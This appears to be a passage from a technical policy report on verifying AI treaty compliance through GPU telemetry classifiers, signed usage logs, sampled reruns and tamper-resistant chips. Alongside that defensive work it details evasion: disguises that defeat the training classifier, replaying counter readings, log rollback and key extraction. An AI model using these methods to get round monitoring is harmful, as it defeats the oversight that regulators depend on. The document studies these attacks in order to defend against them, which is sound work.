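Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that any recent Nvidia GPU provides: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock frequencies, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Reading them once a second did not measurably slow the work. They cite another method, based on a developer's profiling tool, that makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

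The researchers collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs, and in 421 of these they tried to disguise the training. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

The researchers divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. They used labelled examples to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many decision trees, in this case 400, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The forest gives a probability that a window contains training, and a regulator can decide how high this must be to raise an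 alarm.

On runs not used to build it, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and 3.06% of the others (false-positive rate). Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, classified only 89.8% correctly, which suggests that combinations of features matter.

The forest also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of the nine models in turn and trained the forest on the other eight. Accuracy was above 99% for the B200 and 100% for the rest. Forests trained on a single GPU model did much worse, and those trained on consumer GPUs were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs. A regulator would therefore need examples from a variety of hardware, but not necessarily from every new Nvidia chip.

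### Five rounds of disguise

In each of several rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then designed new disguises to fool the current classifier and rebuilt it with examples of those disguises, which they call hardening. The last column shows how often the hardened classifier detected a kind of disguise when they withheld all examples of that kind.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected before hardening | Detected after hardening, with that kind withheld |
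|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Lower memory use; imitation of non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

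When the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected 100% of the training workloads that used it. The tests that withheld those examples are more relevant to a regulator, because an operator could invent a disguise that nobody has seen. In those tests, the average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 kinds of disguise from the first four rounds, and 92.2% when the two kinds from the fifth round were included.

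These averages are too optimistic as a forecast, because an operator would look for the disguise that worked best. The hardest disguise to detect, at 43%, was training that changed only a small fraction of the model's weights, mixed with a lot of inference. Light fine-tuning of this kind can't build a frontier model from scratch, so it would matter most under an agreement that also restricted changes to existing models.

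Disguising a training run also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp, who used a current probe outside the chip, found that four disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. An operator might accept this delay for a small secret project, but it would be a serious handicap in a race to build the best model.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a "disaster scenario" in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. They have released their own classifier publicly, so developers can get that version without stealing it. A regulator could build a private one from other data, but keeping it secret would be awkward between rival states, because a government accused of breaking a treaty would want to know how the classifier reached its result. A treaty body should probably assume that operators can study whatever classifier it uses.

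The hardened classifier did better on several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised training on groups of up to eight, even when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari think it recognised the traffic between GPUs, but none of the nine counters measured NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected it indirectly, perhaps from dips in power and utilisation. Adding signed NVLink counters might make such training even harder to hide.

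### The two assumptions

The study assumes that the operator cannot switch off the counters, alter them, or send false readings to the monitor. An operator that could do so would not need to disguise its workload. It could replay readings from real inference while the chip was training. The classifier would correctly identify those readings as inference, so training it on more examples would not help.

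These assumptions are reasonable for a cloud tenant, which does not control the host. A cloud company could therefore use a classifier like this today to check its customers, as long as the regulator trusted the company.

They do not hold for an operator that owns its chips and can alter today's unsigned readings. The 98.2% figure would apply to such an operator only if the chips had silicon-rooted telemetry, which does not yet exist. Rahman and Tajdari call for signed readings, a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, and attestation of the monitoring software. Without attestation, the operator could replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

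The amount of data would be manageable. Nine four-byte readings a second come to about 3.1 megabytes per chip per day, or 31 gigabytes for 10,000 chips. If the chip kept a hash-chained log, it would need to sign only the latest hash, perhaps once a minute. But collecting readings only once a minute, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does by default, would be too slow, because half of the 30-second windows would contain no reading.

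### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose a regulator uses the classifier to check 10,000 lawful jobs, with one verdict per job and the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured. The classifier would wrongly flag about 306 of them. If one job in 1,000 is forbidden, the regulator would also check about ten forbidden jobs, and the classifier would catch nearly all of them. About ten of the roughly 316 alarms, or 3.1%, would be true.

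The share of true alarms depends on how common violations are:

share of true alarms = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of jobs that are forbidden, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate.

| Share of jobs that are forbidden | Forbidden jobs per 10,000 lawful ones | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10,000 | 9,890 | 306 | 97% |
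| 1 in 10 | 1,111 | 1,099 | 306 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 100 | 306 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 306 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |

In the study, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged were training. That figure is so much higher because more than half of all the windows were training. A regulator that expects violations to be rare should expect a much lower figure. If the forbidden jobs used the hardest disguise, only about four of 310 alarms would be true.

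If one job in 1,000 is forbidden, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, around a thirtieth of what the study found, for half the alarms to be correct. The regulator could lower the rate by requiring a higher probability before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more of the disguised training.

The calculation also treats the error rates as rates per job, although the study measured them per 30-second window. A lawful job that runs for an hour fills 120 windows. If errors occurred at random, the classifier would wrongly flag at least one of those windows about 98% of the time, so a regulator that acted on single windows would accuse almost every operator who ran such a job.

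It could instead wait for evidence to build up. If errors are random, an hour is plenty, because out of 120 windows the classifier would flag about four for a lawful job and nearly all for undisguised training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a formal version of this approach on simulated readings from a data centre's power meter. Each lawful five-minute window had a 1% chance of being flagged, or about three false flags a day. Combining the evidence from successive windows reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

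Real errors are less likely to be random, though. A lawful program that looks like training in one window will probably look like training an hour later. Kimpson (2026) found an example in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* when he tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp built for their external probe. The version hardened against disguises labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The unhardened version mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but missed one kind of hidden training completely.

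A company whose chips process prompts all day could not be cleared under the hardened version, however long the regulator watched. If the errors in Rahman and Tajdari's study are similarly concentrated in a few kinds of lawful work, watching for longer will not help much, and 306 false alarms is a realistic estimate. Comparing neighbouring chips has the same limitation. It helps rule out random errors, which are very unlikely to affect a thousand connected chips at once, but those chips could all trigger false alarms together if they were doing the same unusual inference job.

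An alarm is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors follow up and which may have an innocent explanation. If each inquiry took an inspector one day, 306 false alarms would be more than a year's work for one person. The regulator would need quicker checks to try first, such as asking the operator for its records of the job.

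### Training on thousands of chips

The runs in the study averaged less than three minutes, and none used more than eight GPUs. The training most relevant to a treaty uses thousands of chips for weeks.

Such training is probably easier to recognise, because all the chips have to stop and exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, which had no other chips to wait for, and its power draw of about 370 watts varied by only a few watts over the training cycle. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth the power draw of data centres, describes clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs that work in lockstep and can cut their power draw by 80–95% within a fraction of a second at the end of a training step. Kimpson and colleagues simulate a much smaller drop of about 30%, but even that would be far larger than the variation they measured on the single A100.

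One reading a second may be too slow to follow this pattern. Large training runs repeat their cycle about once a second, and a verifier has to take more than two readings per cycle to measure the cycle's frequency. DCGM can supply some counters ten times a second, which would be enough. The cycle also varies with the type of model. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), dense models, which use all their weights for every token, spend well over half of each step calculating. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, can spend more than half of each step communicating. A classifier trained on one type might do worse on the other.

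Data centres also have reasons to smooth their power draw, since sudden swings can strain the electricity grid. A battery between the chips and the grid would hide the cycle from an outside meter but leave the chips' own readings unchanged. Telemetry would lose this advantage if the chips did the smoothing themselves.

### Reinforcement learning

Rahman and Tajdari's list of kinds of training does not include reinforcement learning, which companies use to teach models to reason. In each step, the model answers a batch of questions, another program scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is the same work for the chip as ordinary inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took roughly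 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each step. In the paper's own smaller tests, it took 49–58%.

How this looks to a regulator depends on how the company organises the work. If the same chips alternate between generating and training, their readings should alternate too, and a classifier could flag the training periods. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that run the two stages in parallel on separate groups of GPUs. The chips in the generating group never perform a backward pass, so labelling their work as inference would be correct, even though it is part of a training run. *CTRL* (2026) runs both stages on one GPU at the same time, so that GPU's counters show a mixture of the two.

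Using separate groups of chips to generate answers and adjust the weights could make a training run look much smaller than it is. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days, with 850 generating answers and 150 adjusting the weights. A regulator that counted only the chips flagged as training would record 4,500 chip-days instead of 30,000.

The two groups still have to communicate, because the generating chips need the new weights after each update. Gholipour and colleagues point out that in the simplest systems, unlike in ordinary inference, chips that finish early wait for the longest answers before the next step begins. A regulator might therefore look for regular transfers of weights from one group to the other, or for generating chips that all pause together. It is not yet known whether a classifier could recognise these signs reliably, and companies are trying to eliminate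 the pauses because they waste time.

### Other chips and commercial workloads

All nine GPU models in the study came from Nvidia, and the oldest dated from 2020. The results may not apply to chips designed by AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, which have different counters. An operator could also create more sophisticated disguises by writing its own low-level GPU code, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test. They wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework.

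The lack of commercial workloads may be the greater problem, because false alarms depend on what lawful customers do. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, large data-processing jobs or predictive analytics. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some commercial inference could have a regular cycle like that of training, such as servers that only read prompts or large batches of questions processed together. A regulator that had never seen these workloads could not know how often its classifier would flag them.

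AI companies could fill this gap, but they have little reason to publish readings that might reveal their methods. Academic researchers can label every run, but usually have only a few chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the type of work, GPU-hours and model involved for all their computing. These logs would provide labels on a commercial scale. A company could still mislabel work it wanted to hide, so a regulator would have to check the labels before using them to build a classifier.

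### A public archive of labelled telemetry

Another proposal from 2026 is to start with publicly funded computing clusters, which have many chips and do little secret work. Their operators would publish the GPUs' readings with a label describing each job, and researchers everywhere could use the archive to build and test classifiers. One candidate is Alps in Switzerland, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Its users trained Apertus, a model with published weights and training data, so outsiders could learn a good deal about the work that produced the readings. The archive could later add measurements from outside the chips.

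The proposal is meant to develop the methods and get institutions in different countries used to working together. Researchers need honest volunteers for this because a classifier has to learn from correct labels. The proposal concedes that the volunteers would be the operators nobody is worried about, and that an AI company might contribute some harmless data and then claim that it had accepted verification.

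Such an archive would help most by supplying data on large training runs, which is lacking. It would do less to reduce false alarms, because public research clusters do not serve millions of paying customers. Operators could also use the published data to practise disguising their workloads. A regulator would therefore still have to collect readings from commercial inference, and keep some of them private for testing, before it could say how often its classifier would wrongly flag a lawful company.

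## Signed records of the work a chip has done

The operator could declare each job, and the chip could sign a record for the verifier to check later, instead of a classifier inferring what the chip was doing. With either approach, the verifier needs a complete history, because an operator could otherwise submit signed readings only from quiet days.

The idea of a stored history goes back to Shavit's 2023 design, in which the firmware hashes the weights in a chip's memory at random moments. Ansari explains that the chip could store these hashes or send them to a server the verifier trusts. The hashes can later help show that a declared training run passed through those weights, but the chip would also need a usage log to show how much work it did between hashes.

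### Building a usage log

A designer could build a hash-chained log from standard cryptographic parts, starting with a lifetime count of operations that can only rise. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting a similar count by burning fuses, which nobody can undo. A chip can't burn a fuse for every operation, but it could burn one for each hourly log entry, which would take about 43,800 fuses over five years. It should burn the fuse at the start of the hour. Otherwise, the operator could cut the power just before each entry and erase the record of almost an hour of work. The verifier would count any unfinished hour as an hour at full speed.

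Each entry contains its number *n*, the lifetime total *c*, any other readings *r* and the hash of the entry before it. The chip then calculates the new entry's own hash:

*h*(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ *c*(*n*) ‖ *r*(*n*) ‖ *h*(*n* − 1))

The operator can store the entries on ordinary disks, as long as the chip protects the latest number, total and hash. Once a day, the chip signs these three values together with a nonce from the verifier, and that one signature covers the whole log.

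| Entry | Lifetime total (10¹⁸ operations) | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 700.00 | 3e9a | 81c4 |
| 502 | 701.44 | 81c4 | f07b |
| 503 | 703.60 | f07b | 2d66 |
| 504 | 705.04 | 2d66 | b915 |

The operator might want to hide entry 503, which records an unusually busy period. If it deletes the entry, entry 504 still contains the hash 2d66, which matches none of the remaining entries. Replacing 2d66 with f07b would change the hash of entry 504, which would then differ from the b915 that the chip signed. Deleting the entry would not hide the work anyway, because the lifetime total would still rise by 3.60 between entries 502 and 504. Swapping entries 502 and 503 would also break the hashes, and it would make the lifetime total appear to fall.

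A more careful operator might try a rollback. It would copy the chip's stored state after entry 502, do the forbidden work, and then restore the copy so that the chip wrote a new entry 503 that left out this work. Every hash and signature in the new log would be valid. The fuses prevent this because the operator cannot restore a burnt fuse, so the chip would continue from entry 505. The operator could also send the verifier an old log that ends at entry 502, but that log would have no signature containing today's nonce.

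The log also needs a rule for gaps, because honest operators lose data too. If a disk failure destroys ten days of entries, the lifetime totals show only how much work the chip did in that period, not what kind. A strict verifier could count all of it as training unless the operator shows otherwise. If the chip never reports again, the verifier has no later total to use and would have to assume that the chip ran at full speed from its last signature onwards.

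A verifier can also re-examine old logs when its methods improve. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes running updated classifiers on these logs, which might deter an operator that could fool the current classifier but not a later one.

### Adding up the operations

Compute accounting means measuring how much computing an operator has done and checking that its declared jobs explain the total. Today's counters give percentages, so the verifier has to calculate the number of operations. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

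10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers, no repeated work | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation was really 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation was really 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| All the work used 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
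| A third of the operations were repeats, which do not count | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The total would fall below 10²⁵ only if utilisation were below 13%, so a modest error would not matter here, though it would for an operator close to the threshold.

Repeated work is harder to deal with. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. An agreement would have to specify which figure counts. A dishonest operator could also claim repeats that never happened. In the example with 10,000 chips, falsely describing a third of the work as repeats would hide about 10²⁵ operations, enough to train another model up to the threshold.

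If the verifier knows only how many hours the chips ran, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how long the declared jobs should have taken if run efficiently. At 50% utilisation, a job of 10²⁵ operations takes 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest operator that managed only 40% would need 7.0 million, and the extra 1.4 million would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by using realistic estimates and by helping operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

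Accounting can also help show what an operator has not done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes signed "receipts" for every job, which the operator adds up and compares with the full capacity of its chips, including idle time. Suppose the operator in the example can show that it used 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations for inference and 0.8 × 10²⁵ to train one model. The remaining 0.3 × 10²⁵ is too little to train a secret model past the threshold from scratch. But secretly using it to continue training the declared model would bring that model to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is past the threshold. Four such remainders in a year would add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The verifier therefore has to keep the unexplained share well below the threshold and add it up over time.

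### One large run or several small ones

The same 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could have trained one model in four stages or four separate models with about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations each, all below the threshold.

*Technical Options* proposes telling these cases apart by attaching the operation counts to the data. For the data it holds, each chip keeps a table of how many operations every chip has contributed, and sends the table with any results. The receiving chip adds new entries to its own table and keeps the higher number where both tables list the same chip.

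Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If the chips kept only a running sum, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the table, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips typically exchange during training.

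In reinforcement learning, the generated answers would carry the operation counts of the chips that produced them, so the model's total would include those operations as well as the ones used to adjust its weights. *Technical Options* notes that the total might omit operations used on failed attempts that the generating chips never send on.

An operator could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and reloading the model as "training data". To prevent this, the hardware would hash all data from outside, and an auditor would confirm that the hashes belonged to genuine training data. Alternatively, the rules could require outside data to be several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, *Technical Options* estimates that reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. All this requires new hardware, such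 as a guarantee processor.

### Declaring jobs and rerunning samples

Baker and colleagues propose workload records to check whether a company trained its model on the data it declared, which operation counts do not show. When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and users' data. System software that the verifier has approved checks this declaration against the code and data, or signs a log so that the verifier can check it later. The chip could sign hashes of the logged data, so the data itself would not have to leave the operator's premises at that stage.

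The software can't treat whatever leaves the cluster as the finished model, because an operator could encode forbidden weights in an innocent-looking file. It also has to track what happens inside the cluster.

Ordinary software can already produce similar records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform that hashes the datasets and models used in training and signs the results. But the platform signs everything with a single key that it manages, so whoever controls the platform could sign a false record. If each chip held its own key, the operator would have to defeat the chip's protection to forge a record.

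A signed record can still describe a job falsely, so the verifier reruns samples of the work. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include this step. Suppose a 90-day run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, every hour, giving 2,160 intervals. The verifier picks 21 at random. For each interval, it hashes the checkpoint at its start to confirm that it is the one the chips recorded, repeats the hour of training from there, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

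If 10% of the intervals were false, the verifier would have an 89% chance of finding at least one, but only a 19% chance if 1% were false. The reruns use about 1% of the original computing, which would still take a cluster of 100 similar chips almost 90 days.

Checking inference takes less computation because each answer is a small job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre and challenging the operator to produce the data behind randomly chosen hashes. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

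The reruns need to take place somewhere the verifier cannot copy the operator's weights. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", where the verifier supplies and secures the chips and the operator controls what information leaves. Confidential computing is an alternative if both sides trust the hardware.

A successful rerun shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but the operator may have obtained that result in another way. For example, a "training" program could copy finished weights hidden in its data, and the rerun would still reproduce the checkpoint perfectly. Baker and colleagues would check that the code has the normal structure of a training program, and that the starting weights and data order are verifiably random. They also cite a test of whether each checkpoint has memorised the data used just before it was saved, as a genuine one should.

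Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments. Random ordering also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it learns. This is probably the most important gap in the method, since companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data instead.

### When an honest rerun gives a different result

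Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the answer. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0, but 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 as 4. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order their parallel calculations finish, so running the same program twice can produce slightly different weights and therefore completely different hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a hash mismatch after retraining proves nothing.

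For training, the verifier should therefore use hashes only to identify the saved checkpoints, and compare the rerun's weights numerically with the weights in those checkpoints. Starting the rerun from a saved checkpoint helps because differences have only an hour to build up. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain* finds that such statistical checks do not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

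Exact repetition is more realistic for inference. Baker and colleagues recommend that the operator record the seeds of its random number generators and that both sides use integer arithmetic, in which the order of additions does not matter. The verifier should also rerun whole batches of requests, because in some mixture-of-experts models the other requests in a batch affect which part of the model handles a given request. Exact repetition is possible for training too, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, but it would probably slow GPUs somewhat.

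### Withheld records and undeclared work

An operator could declare its lawful jobs honestly and withhold the record of a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to expose this:

- The chip stores a count of the records it has produced and signs the count with a nonce, so the verifier can tell if any are missing.
- The chip keeps the records in ordinary memory, which loses its contents without power. The verifier gives it a password at start-up and later asks for it back, to confirm that the chip has been on throughout.
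- Each record includes the amount of computing used, and the verifier compares the sum with the chip's total.
- The chip restricts its own functions unless the verifier regularly confirms that it has received the records.

A count works only if the chip creates a record for every job. An operator that could load different system software might run a job with no record, so Baker and colleagues require secure boot that nobody can disable without leaving evidence. An operator might also connect chips that lack the recording software to others that have it, so the recording chips would have to check their neighbours' identities, or the host processor would have to list every chip in the job.

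Some undeclared work may be lawful and have nothing to do with AI. For a physics simulation, the verifier could rerun the steps between two saved states, much as it would for training. An operator could also move such work to ordinary processors, or disclose less sensitive jobs to the verifier.

The operator also has to keep the original data, because the work can't be rerun from a hash alone. Cankaya and colleagues would require operators to store the data for as long as the agreement demands. This conflicts with users' privacy, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to retain any data. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting customers with little data. The verifier would check a few of these customers and otherwise take their word.

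### PAL\*M: signed records on existing hardware

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that produces signed records for large language models. It runs on an Intel server with one H100, both in confidential-computing mode. Its software hashes a job's inputs, runs the job and hashes the outputs. The server's processor then signs a record containing these hashes and a measurement of the software, and the record also includes the GPU's attestation.

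For training, the hashes cover the dataset, the settings, the model's architecture and the finished weights. A regulator that trusts the hardware and has approved the software can conclude that the model was trained on that dataset, without seeing the dataset or the model. Records can also form a chain. For example, one record can link a dataset to a fine-tuned model, and another can link that model to one of its answers.

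Training programs read large datasets in random order from an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record after the software has hashed the dataset. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together within a fixed range of numbers. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so shuffling does not affect the final value. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the operator can't substitute one record for another.

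The tests measured how much time this adds to confidential computing:

| Job | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, with 124 million weights | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Answering 50 questions in chat sessions with Llama 3.1 | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Answering one question with Llama 3.1 | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |

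Hashing the Llama model takes most of the extra time in the last two rows, whether the model answers one question or 50. Hashing a training record takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the model, so it adds proportionally less time for models that spend longer on each record. These overheads are small for evidence of this quality, but they exclude the slowdown from confidential computing itself.

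Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated tool to prove that the protocol resists an attacker who controls the host's software. They excluded physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory connections or swapping the GPU. They also left side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, to other defences. PAL\*M therefore suits a cloud customer better than an operator with its own chips and a laboratory. They left training across many machines for future work, so the system cannot yet cover the runs that matter most for a treaty.

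A PAL\*M record also shows only that a declared job took place. It doesn't count operations or show what the GPU did for the rest of the day, so a regulator would still need a usage log to look for undeclared work.

### Declared records and counters compared

| | Inference from counters | Declared records |
|---|---|---|
| What they prove | How busy the chip was, and probably whether it was training | Which program and data produced a result, if the reruns and other checks succeed |
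| What they disclose | Patterns of activity, which may give away some methods | Hashes at first, then code, data and weights inside a protected cluster |
| What new hardware they need | A way to sign the counters, preferably directly in silicon | None for a first version; protected counts and stronger secure boot for complete records |

O'Gara and colleagues expect operators to evade counters by adding irrelevant calculations or by spreading work across several data centres. Declared records make adding calculations riskier, because the operator has to invent a job that explains them and produces matching results when rerun. Spreading work across data centres remains a problem for both counters and declared records unless the verifier can combine records from every site.

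Counters cover work the operator would rather not declare, and they can help a verifier choose which records to rerun. If a job declared as inference looks like training to the classifier, the verifier can demand the data behind that record instead of relying on a random sample. *Technical Options* suggests that operators could otherwise keep detailed logs on their own premises and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or release them after a delay, when the technical secrets in them are less valuable.

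The hardware for declared records could cost far more than the table implies. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand a determined state, and nobody can repair flaws in the silicon after manufacture. If the chips had to be replaced, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

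## Protecting the chip's keys, firmware and counters from its operator

Signed readings, location checks and workload records all depend on a secret key inside a machine that belongs to the party under suspicion. Most work on chip security assumes that the owner is defending the chip against outsiders. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), for example, is about protecting an accelerator's valuable contents, such as the weights of the owner's model, from outsiders. In verification, the owner is the possible attacker. It has the chip in its own building, can buy spares to practise on, and can work undisturbed for years. The guards and locked doors that normally protect a chip would also keep the verifier out.

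A few other devices, such as payment terminals and pay-TV equipment, must also resist tampering by the people who hold them. But a state that defeats an AI chip's protection might gain a forbidden model, which is worth far more than free television, and it could spend far more on the attempt than a pay-TV pirate could.

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with AI companies on security. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed for attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is meant to protect an AI company from foreign spies, so it can rely on the company's own guards and staff checks. A verifier might face an attacker of the same size that is already inside the building.

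### What each link needs

A reading passes through several steps between the sensor and the verifier, and the operator can make it unreliable by compromising any one of them.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Which operators it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sensors | The chip signs a false reading | Owners with ordinary tools; a state could still alter some chips |
| Isolated counters | Software resets or rewrites a total | Cloud tenants and most owners |
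| A key that nobody can read out | Another computer imitates the chip | Cloud tenants and most owners; it only slows a state down |
| Signed firmware without rollback | The chip runs altered code, or an old version with a known flaw | Cloud tenants and owners, unless they find a new flaw |
| A trusted clock | The operator stretches an hour, or a three-month licence | Owners without laboratory equipment |
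| Revocation of stolen keys | A stolen key remains valid | Nobody in advance; it limits the damage once the verifier learns of the theft |

If an owner altered a circuit board so that the power sensor registered half the current, a chip drawing 700 watts would sign a reading of 350 watts. Sensors inside the chip or in a sealed enclosure are harder to tamper with. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also recommends several independent measurements, because an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. For example, a reading of 350 watts would be suspicious if the chip also reported that its tensor cores were 90% busy.

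A counter is isolated if software can read it but not write to it. Ansari notes that the performance counters on current chips are accessible through firmware interfaces, so a firmware flaw could expose them. A cloud tenant is a more plausible threat to the counters than to other parts of the chain, because the tenant's programs run on the chip itself.

Signed firmware needs rollback protection. The chip keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and will not load anything older. If version 14 fixes a serious flaw and the minimum is 14, version 13 will not load, even though the maker's signature on it is still valid. But the minimum does not rise if the owner never installs version 14. This may not matter much for verification, because the signed report shows which version is running and the verifier can reject an outdated one. For rules that the chip itself enforces, Petrie and colleagues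 suggest making the chip stop working unless it receives an update about every three months.

Enforcing a deadline requires a clock that the owner cannot stop. A verifier that can send a nonce every hour can check the chip's clock from outside, but a chip in a data centre with no internet connection has to keep its own time. Counting the chip's clock cycles is simpler, but an operator could switch the chip off and save the unused time for later. To detect this, *Technical Options* suggests requiring usage reports. It also suggests delivering licences to isolated sites through data diodes, devices that let data in but not out.

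### One key for each chip

Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip, so an attacker who breaks one chip can't use it to imitate the others. The unique key doesn't make any individual chip harder to break.

Suppose each chip has its own key, and a state laboratory spends three days on each chip to extract it, ruining a third of the chips it tries. To falsify reports from 3,000 chips, the state would have to work on 4,500, which would keep 37 laboratories busy for a year. If all the chips shared one key, a few days' work might be enough.

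The same reasoning can apply within a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes that each accelerator contain thousands of independent security blocks, each of which checks for a valid licence. An attacker could not unlock the chip by disabling a single block. The blocks would be spread across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them, which Ansari considers the design's weakness.

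Unique keys don't protect against a flaw in the firmware that every chip of a model runs. A software attack can spread to 10,000 machines with almost no extra effort. The maker's signing keys are also a shared weakness. Anyone who stole Nvidia's could certify fake chips or sign altered firmware, so the verifier depends on the maker's security as well as the chip's.

### Revoking a stolen key

Once the verifier discovers that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the chip's certificate and reject any later report signed with that key. If the original chip and a thief using a copy of its key both send reports, the theft will eventually show up as two different records signed with the same sequence number. A careful thief would stop the original chip from reporting, and the verifier would then need an inspection or a tip-off to discover the theft. If an inspector last found the chip intact 90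 days ago, the verifier can no longer rely on any report received since, because it does not know when the key was stolen.

A flaw in a whole chip model is harder to deal with, because revoking a million keys would leave honest operators unable to prove anything. The H100's design partly solves this problem. Its attestation key depends on its firmware, so a firmware fix also gives the chip a new key, and the verifier can stop accepting the old one. If attackers have obtained the secrets stored in the fuses, an update cannot help, because nobody can change the fuses. The verifier would then have to send inspectors or require new chips.

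### Resistance, evidence and response

Security engineers distinguish several kinds of protection against physical interference:

- **Tamper resistance** makes interference slow, expensive or likely to ruin the device.
- **Tamper evidence** means that interference leaves a lasting sign, such as a broken seal or a log entry.
- **Tamper response** is an action the device takes by itself when it senses interference, such as erasing its keys.

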